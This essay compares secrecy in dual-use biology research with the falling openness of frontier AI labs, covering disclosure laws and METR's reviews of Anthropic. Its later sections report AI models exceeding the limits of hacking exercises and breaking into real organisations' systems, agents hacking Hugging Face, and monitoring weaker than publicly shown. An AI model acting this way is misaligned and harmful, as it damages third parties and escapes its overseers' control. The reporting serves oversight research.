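H5N1 bird flu does not spread easily between people, but it killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2018, or about 53%, though doctors probably missed many mild cases. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his group had made a form that spread between laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. The US government's biosecurity advisory board opposed publishing the papers as written, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls on Fouchier's. Flu researchers paused such work. The board changed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers were published by the end of June.

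Opponents of publication feared that the viruses' sequences would make it much easier to create a damaging strain. Supporters replied that people who monitor bird flu needed to know which changes to look for. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a choice between two threats, because publishing the sequences helps a malicious person but withholding them makes the natural virus harder to monitor. They also think officials stepped in too late, since Fouchier had already announced the result when the board objected, and hostile people can learn from a loud public quarrel which findings experts fear most.

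Horsepox, another relative of smallpox, may no longer exist in nature. David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta recreated it for Tonix, which hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine. Critics said the paper describing the work would encourage others to recreate smallpox itself. *PLOS ONE*'s committee on risky research reviewed the paper and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Whom a paper helps

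A paper may help both attackers and defenders, so Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask which side gains more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* focuses mainly on AI research, but their question suits these disputes well.

Publication matters most to attackers who can use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose ten hostile groups are interested in some technique. Two have state laboratories that would find it anyway, and five could not use it even with the paper. Publishing helps the other three. A paper that leaves out the details might help only one of those three, while a full protocol might also enable some of the five to use the technique.

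How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a defence is possible and how fast it can reach people. Software makers can often fix a reported flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Vaccines take far longer, and for some viruses, such as HIV, nobody has managed to make one. So biologists have more reason for caution than computer-security researchers, who usually publish once the software's maker has had time to respond.

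Scientists often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that a rival will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defense because every laboratory could use it. They say researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Secrecy can also delay the discovery that a threat is smaller than it seemed. In 2013 scientists in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize. After consulting officials, they and the journal left out the gene sequence, which limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacteria and tested them, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

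Paul Keim, a biologist who commented on the case, called it unethical to impede competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". Outsiders can't easily challenge a safety reason, so it makes a convenient excuse. Smith and Sandbrink warn that researchers with badly documented or invented data might cite security concerns to avoid sharing it.

### Did company secrets prevent misuse?

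Companies keep secret what would be valuable to competitors, which need not be what a terrorist would want. Tonix, the commercial sponsor of the horsepox study, wanted attention. It announced the work in a press release in March 2017, ten months before the paper appeared, and applied for patents, which are public documents. Its commercial interests helped spread knowledge that critics wanted kept secret.

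Trade secrets might still protect people by accident, since a company that hides its production methods from competitors also hides them from weapons makers. Lewis and colleagues note that practical know-how, which scientists seldom write down, may be an important barrier to misuse.

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which commercial secrecy stopped an attack. The Soviet weapons programme had its own specialists. One person with scientific training and access to research materials probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and a drug company's secrecy would not have hindered someone like that.

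The lack of known successes is weak evidence against secrecy, because a success would leave almost no trace. A group that gave up because it could not work out a production method would not announce this, and the company would never learn that anyone had wanted its method. Even with the group's records, investigators would have to show that the missing secret mattered more than a shortage of money or skill. Secrecy for safety's sake is hard to assess for the same reason. After the mousepox paper, stories circulated of scientists who had destroyed virus stocks after a worrying result and never published it. Some of them may have prevented a disaster, but outsiders cannot check. The harms of secrecy, such as the missing reports in gene therapy, are easier to find, so the historical record probably makes secrecy look somewhat worse than it was.

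Companies have made a clearer contribution by checking their customers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to the years after 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private groups wrote software for screening orders, which DNA manufacturers could use voluntarily. Screening doesn't depend on secrecy, because a manufacturer can refuse to make a suspicious sequence even if it is public.

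### Controlled access

Controlled access means letting some people use information without publishing it. Smith and Sandbrink take medical records as their model. Researchers who want data from Britain's general practices must show who they are, who funds them and what they plan to do. In a stricter version, they send in their analysis program and receive the results without seeing the data. A public entry can still describe the restricted file, so the scientists who made it get credit.

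These systems have drawbacks. Scientists have complained that the NIH's controlled database of genetic and medical information is needlessly hard to use. If the gatekeepers judge applicants by their institutions' reputations, they may shut out good scientists in poorer countries. And in 2025 the NIH excluded Chinese and Russian institutions, which shows that gatekeepers can judge people by their nationality instead of their intentions.

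AI has made the question more urgent, because developers train biological models on public data. At a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI systems develop weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with restrictions suited to its risk. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), in *Science*, would restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data, keep almost everything else open, and have governments review the restrictions regularly.

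According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), some developers voluntarily leave viral data out of training, but they have no expert guidance on which data are risky. If the data are on the web, anyone who can modify the model can add them back. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) therefore asks developers to also control access to the tools according to risk.

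Nobody has settled how broad the restrictions should be. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, asks whether covering data on human pathogens would be enough. Restrictions could also delay the response to an epidemic, a concern that *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) addresses.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. New rules were due within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed and no rules had been issued. Officials paused 40 projects that year, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

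The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm by, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one. Earlier rules depended on lists of pathogens, while this policy covers any biological agent. A single independent body will review borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

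Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The paused projects remain on hold until the NIH sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

The policy intervenes before an experiment starts, as both Lewis's group and Smith and Sandbrink had recommended, and leaves decisions about publication mostly to scientists and editors. It suggests, but does not require, that journals consider stricter review for risky papers. It exempts purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern.

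The NIH is rewriting its recombinant DNA guidelines, first issued nearly fifty years ago. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards. From July 2027, federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*. In June 2026 the heads of four AI companies joined DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening compulsory (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026).

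Other countries often have little oversight to build on. Smith and Sandbrink cite an index in which only 1% of countries had adequate oversight of such research.

American rules still largely exclude companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal oversight of privately funded work generally covers only a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow its procedures, though ignoring them may count against later applications. Its drafters acknowledge that stopping such research altogether would take a new law.

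Universities with federal life-science funding must report each year on risky work that others pay for, and officials will treat those reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. If a company paid for a study like the horsepox one at such a university today, the university would have to tell the government, but the policy would not forbid the work, and the public might hear nothing until the company chose to announce it.

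## How frontier AI labs came to publish less

Private companies do much of the most advanced AI research, and until recently hardly any laws specified what they had to publish. Many of them published a great deal anyway in the 2010s, so their later shift toward publishing less is easier to date than the move toward secrecy in molecular biology.

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts using training data such as text from the web. A lab can release the weights, so that anyone can run the model, and keep the data and training method secret. It can also describe the method in a paper and keep the weights secret.

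### From OpenAI's promise to DeepMind's embargo

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. But in a private email in January 2016, which OpenAI released in 2024 during a dispute with co-founder Elon Musk, another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as the lab got closer to building powerful AI. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything helped with recruitment. Herbert Boyer had wanted Genentech's scientists to publish for much the same reason.

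Google also shared its research. In 2017 its researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. OpenAI used the design for its own text generators and released the first, GPT-1, with its code and weights.

OpenAI first withheld a model in February 2019, when it released only a small version of GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce disinformation. It then released larger versions and, in November, the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was more like the delay in publishing the bird flu papers than like keeping a trade secret, because OpenAI did eventually release the full model.

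OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 model, and instead sold access to it. The GPT-3 paper still gave the number of parameters and the mix of training data. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 omitted both, along with the hardware, the amount of computation and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". According to Björkegren, much of the industry came to keep its weights and training procedures secret.

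Google restricted publication later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, had tightened its internal review of papers and placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers said the company had become reluctant to publish work that would help competitors or make its Gemini model look worse than theirs. Blumenthal's surveys of biologists counted only delays of more than six months, so they would not have counted an embargo of exactly that length. Some biologists also admitted delaying results they did not want, a precedent for Google's reported reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons.

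### What the Transparency Index measures

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they tell the public about their main models. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, its abilities and risks, and what happens after its release. To satisfy one indicator, for example, a company must disclose its five main sources for each way it acquires training data.

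*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. The table shows how the three editions differed.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers collected | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
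| 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies to disclose information. Companies that filled in a report for the index disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators. In several cases, the new information was only that they had not used human labour to create training data.

The fall in 2025 is also partly due to a change in method. The researchers rewrote the indicators that year, adding questions on how companies acquire data, how people use their models, and how companies monitor that use. Companies tend to say little about the first two, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points.

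The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time and averaged about 22, judging from the published scores, while the other nine averaged about 49. Without the four newcomers, the average would have fallen by about 9 points instead of 17, and some of that smaller decline could be due to the new questions or to companies that had dropped out.

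Individual scores are more informative. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, which the new questions could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French lab, from 55 to 18. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves. But they had to do the same for Anthropic, which lost only 5 points.

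The best evidence of a real decline is that companies have stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained it had broken a public commitment.

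IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and gave enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct its training data. So disclosure on this scale is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses and does not compete to have the strongest model. The five big American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

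### Start-ups that never led a paper

In July 2026, John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies how scientists do research, and his group posted a preprint on publishing by AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. Celina Zhao described it in *Science*, and Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* largely reproduces her story. The group identified all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025 and searched for papers with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually mark the people who led the work.

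Researchers found 2,077 papers from the companies, of which 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had no papers. The companies accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. The most-cited 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

In 2015, Ioannidis pointed out that Theranos, a blood-testing company, had published no peer-reviewed research. The press exposed its technology months later. In 2019, he and two colleagues published a study of 47 highly valued health companies, of which 18 were still private start-ups and 29 had been sold or gone public. Muoio reports in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* that the first group had published 425 papers and the second 413. Healthcare Dive reports that three of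 the private companies and five of the others had published nothing.

About one in six health companies had no papers, compared with more than half of the AI companies. The health companies averaged about 18 papers each, and the AI companies fewer than seven.

The difference looks larger than it is, because the 2019 health study counted any paper that a company had helped to write, while the 2026 AI study counted only papers that a company researcher had led. A hospital paper with company staff in the middle of its author list would have counted under the 2019 rule but not the 2026 one. On the other hand, the AI study included preprints, while the health study searched only PubMed, a database of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical literature. Many AI start-ups probably also build products on other companies' models and have little research to report.

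Investors objected to the 2019 study with arguments that AI companies could now use. According to The Stanford Daily, Racquel Bracken of the venture capital firm Venrock said the sample leaned towards technology companies and away from biology. A co-author replied that fewer than a third of the companies were in digital health. Another investor, Nina Kjellson, thought publication was only a small part of what keeps private research rigorous. Ioannidis told the newspaper that he did not expect start-ups to become "publication factories" and that a single well-documented paper might be enough. He also conceded to MedCity News, in *Health unicorns' valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds*, that a start-up could reasonably have other priorities.

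The 2026 preprint did not count blog posts or technical reports that companies publish themselves. This omission matters more for AI than it would for medicine, because many AI companies now announce results this way. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, calls this the "blogification" of research. The preprint also leaves out Google, Meta and other public companies, which have published far more than most start-ups.

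### Company authors at conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, so company participation can be tracked over time. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyze all 56,800 main papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, though it stayed above its 2014 level.

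Two other studies found similar timing. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) found that the share of papers written jointly by company and university researchers at two of these conferences rose from 2018 and fell after 2020 or 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the funders named in papers' acknowledgments and found that company-funded papers rose from 4% of papers at ten conferences in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the big companies may be moving to their own channels.

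Coakley and colleagues write of a decline in the number of company papers, but they plot the percentage of papers that came from companies. The five conferences grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024, so the company share would have had to fall by more than about 45% for the number to decline.

The decline is also not universal. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that company authors were becoming more common in research on language, the field closest to chatbots. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that collaboration with companies rose quickly in computer vision between 2020 and 2024 but fell to 11.43% of papers in machine learning. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) could identify the authors' employers for 28,370 AI preprints from 2025, and about 35% of those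 had a company author.

I doubt any of these counts could detect the change people complain about. If a lab used to publish its best training method and now publishes a minor result instead, its total stays the same. Coakley and colleagues found that from 2018 on, company papers tended to document their experiments better than university papers did, and one explanation they offer is that companies now submit mostly work that no longer gives them an advantage. To find out what the labs hold back, somebody would have to survey their researchers about delayed and abandoned papers, as Blumenthal's group surveyed biologists, but no such survey seems to exist.

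Outside the leading labs, AI research has become much more open. The share of experimental papers in Coakley's sample that shared code and used open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Complaints of secrecy in AI are mostly about a few companies that train the strongest models, whereas in biology they were about ordinary university laboratories.

### What the labs still release

Some companies did release their models' weights. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called Llama, shared its code and training details, and offered the weights to approved researchers. Somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek later released open weights too. In 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, but kept its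 strongest models closed.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models less than a year old and American developers had 15.8%, though independent users and international groups had more than either. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3. Mistral did the same with its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed on 1 December with its Ergo model, which The Rundown AI describes in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

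Open weights let outsiders run, test and adapt a model, which is more than most papers allow, but they do not show how the company made it. Models that came with information about their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 on the transparency index even though their main models had open weights. Companies like these release the model but withhold the method, the reverse of biologists' old complaint that a colleague had published the method and kept the mouse.

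Labs also publish results they lose little by sharing. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its October 2026 release of a computer-checked proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how waves focus. Anyone can check the proof without knowing how OpenAI trained the model that found it. The company gets credit for being first, and its competitors learn almost nothing they could use.

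Most big labs also issue system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. These contain a lot of information, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often explained too little about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately showed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, an overlap that could make a model look better than it is.

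Labs still publish safety research too, much of it on their own websites, and they still publish at conferences. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced more than 175 accepted papers at one of the largest conferences, eight months after the reports of DeepMind's embargo. This is consistent with the reports, which were about a small class of strategic papers.

### Copying, patents, speed and safety

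The GPT-4 report gave competition and safety as reasons in a single phrase, without indicating which mattered more. That week, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change. He also said that in a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise", a remark Björkegren quotes.

AI labs have reason to worry about copying. OpenAI and others built on Google's transformer paper to make products that now compete with Google's. A rival who reads about a drug company's process may still lack the right yeast strain, but a well-funded AI lab can often rebuild an algorithm from a good description. After Meta released Llama, other developers quickly produced many variants.

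Patents offer little protection against this. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told Zhao that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it, while AI companies have learned that they often gain little by disclosing technical advances. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta doubted that anybody was paying for it. Since 2014, American courts have also been wary of patents on abstract ideas carried out by a computer, and a patent owner can rarely see what runs inside a competitor's data centre. Ioannidis and his colleagues argued in 2019 that openly reported research does not threaten a patented invention, which is a fair argument for drug companies but a weaker one for AI labs.

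Labs began to publish less when their AI models became worth a great deal of money. Weak patents cannot explain the timing, because patents were no stronger in 2017, when Google published the transformer. While an algorithm earned little, a company lost little by publishing it, and doing so helped it hire good researchers. Once the algorithm could support a large business, the company had no patent to protect it and kept it secret, as the model of Gans and colleagues would predict.

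Peer review can take months or years, and a model may be out of date by then, so companies have good reason to prefer a blog post to a journal. But a blog post can contain as much technical detail as a paper, and a lab can post a preprint within days. The need for speed might therefore explain missing journal articles, and perhaps thin documentation at launch, but it hardly explains why a lab would deliberately leave a model's size out of a report.

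The risk of lawsuits is probably another reason labs publish less, though companies seldom mention it. Authors and publishers have sued several AI companies for training on copyrighted work, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. If a lab published its training sources, other copyright owners could see whether they had a claim.

Safety is the hardest motive to test, because a lab acting out of self-interest would often withhold the same work. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, but a lab that cared only about its competitors would do the same. Björkegren notes that some observers were suspicious because the secrecy began when models became commercially useful. But more useful models are usually also more dangerous, so the timing fits both explanations.

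The safety argument for secrecy depends on what a lab withholds. It is strongest for the weights of a powerful model, because users can remove the model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. It is weaker for training methods, because publishing them may mainly help other companies catch up, although Anthropic would count that as a danger in itself. For many other facts, the argument is hard to make at all. Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed none of the key information about energy use, carbon emissions or water use. Publishing water use would not help anyone build a weapon, though energy figures might help a competitor estimate how much computation the training took.

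## What the biology record implies for oversight of AI labs

Biologists' experience can guide the oversight of AI only where the two fields work alike, and they differ most in who employs the leading researchers. In 1980, a biologist with a company contract usually kept a university post, a federal grant, and colleagues who expected a reply when they asked for a cell line. The people who train the strongest AI models work for the companies that own them.

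*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With credit for joint papers split among the authors' employers, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. But the company papers averaged about 78 citations, against about 22 for the university papers. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect fame, since people who experiment on a company's model tend to cite the company's paper, but fame alone seems unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

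Genentech and Celera are better guides to what a frontier AI lab will share than surveys of university biologists are. Both companies shared mainly what helped them hire scientists or earn credit.

Companies also hold information that no university could produce. Strauss and colleagues list records of model use, reports of safety incidents, and internal test results. A biologist who was refused a mouse could eventually make another, but nobody outside OpenAI can recreate what its users typed. This may be one reason only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial advice.

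### Patents, mice and model weights

Patents caused much of the argument in biology, but they cause little in AI because labs protect their methods as trade secrets. The NIH could bargain with DuPont because everyone knew what the company was restricting, but nobody can bargain over a training method that a lab has never mentioned.

AI labs may not be able to keep secrets for as long as a drug company can keep a yeast strain secret, because engineers often move between labs. California does not enforce most contracts that bar them from working for a rival. But secrets that leak this way reach competitors and not officials or the public, when an overseer would want the opposite.

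Withholding model weights is more like refusing to send a colleague a lab mouse, because the holder controls access simply by not sharing. The reasons for withholding differ, though. Most geneticists who refused requests said that filling them took too much effort, but copying a file takes almost none. People can also misuse released weights, whereas a shared mouse rarely endangers anyone.

A lab can also let outsiders test a model without publishing its weights, a compromise that was not possible with mice. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on hacking exercises without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately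 connected the exercise to the internet, a practice it has since ended. It published its own report on the incident, so the public learned about a fault in a private model from a government tester.

### Who has a hold over a lab

The comparison between biology and AI mostly fails on sharing rules. Those rules worked in biology because scientists needed grants and journals, and frontier labs need neither. Conference organisers can ask for code with the papers they receive, but they have no influence over papers a lab never submits.

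Labs need customers and investors, which gives governments some leverage. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must tell buyers about its serious risks. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

AI has no public rival comparable to the Human Genome Project. No government or charity trains models as strong as the leading companies'. Other companies release open-weight models that trail the strongest closed ones by some months, and in time these may undercut a lab's sales as GenBank undercut Celera's subscriptions. But they would not help oversight in the same way, because the human genome is the same whoever sequences it, while a safety test on one company's open model doesn't show whether another company monitors its own agents properly.

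### What METR saw

Celera's critics had a public rival to the company, but AI's overseers so far have mainly had METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Updates* list five reviews, in just over a year beginning in October 2025, of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic removes some passages from the public versions, and METR has sometimes read a fuller version. For a review in March 2026, METR received five passages that the public did not (METR 2026).

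In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research in any field, but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

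The October review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

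That finding is the clearest sign so far that secrecy at an AI lab has misled outsiders about safety, because the public version made the monitoring look better than the full version did. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it redacted nothing, so the public learned that the missing examples mattered, though not what they were.

The November assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for a total of about 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models.

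METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

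The evidence that remained public supports the conclusion less firmly. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A reader with only these figures could believe that Anthropic had barely sped up.

Anthropic's August report also differed between its public and private versions. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it said was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public version left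 out the uncertainty that mattered most to a reader judging how close the company was to a danger threshold, though it stated nothing false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The argument over the redactions

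Anthropic makes the same argument for using independent evaluators that drug companies make for dealing with the FDA. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

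Without redactions, there might have been no assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who thinks the situation at the labs is grim, wished for fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. Companies also have reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* mention that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

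The prospect of outside review can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

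One objection to the arrangement is that the public can check so little. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the conclusion depended on judgement. That makes the redactions matter more, because another competent group might have interpreted the evidence differently, and no other group will be able to examine it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. However, METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, and it has raised commitments of about $71 million, so it does not appear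 to depend on the company's goodwill. But it cannot halt a model's release as the FDA can halt a trial, and Gyges is right that this makes it a poor comparison to a regulator.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, makes a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can choose a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing. Cotra thinks METR came close to this standard in its August 2026 report on OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, because the report's readers could interpret the evidence about as well as its writers could.

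The November assessment fell well short of that, probably because of its subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is a much more valuable secret than the misbehaviour of its agents. Unfortunately, it is also what the public most needs to know if the danger comes from AI building better AI.

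Anthropic has since changed its terms. On 15 October it announced that it was placing six METR staff in its offices with company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026), the company cannot veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified. Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

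The NIH's 2001 rule for gene therapy gave officials the final decision on what was confidential. Anthropic's new terms allow METR to object, but the company still decides. A newspaper might embarrass the company into backing down, but that is weaker protection than an official who can overrule it.

### What the law makes labs disclose

Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily, but several governments now require some disclosure from large developers of general-purpose models. The table lists separately what each law requires them to disclose to the public and to officials.

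| Law | To the public | To officials | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None required |
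| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
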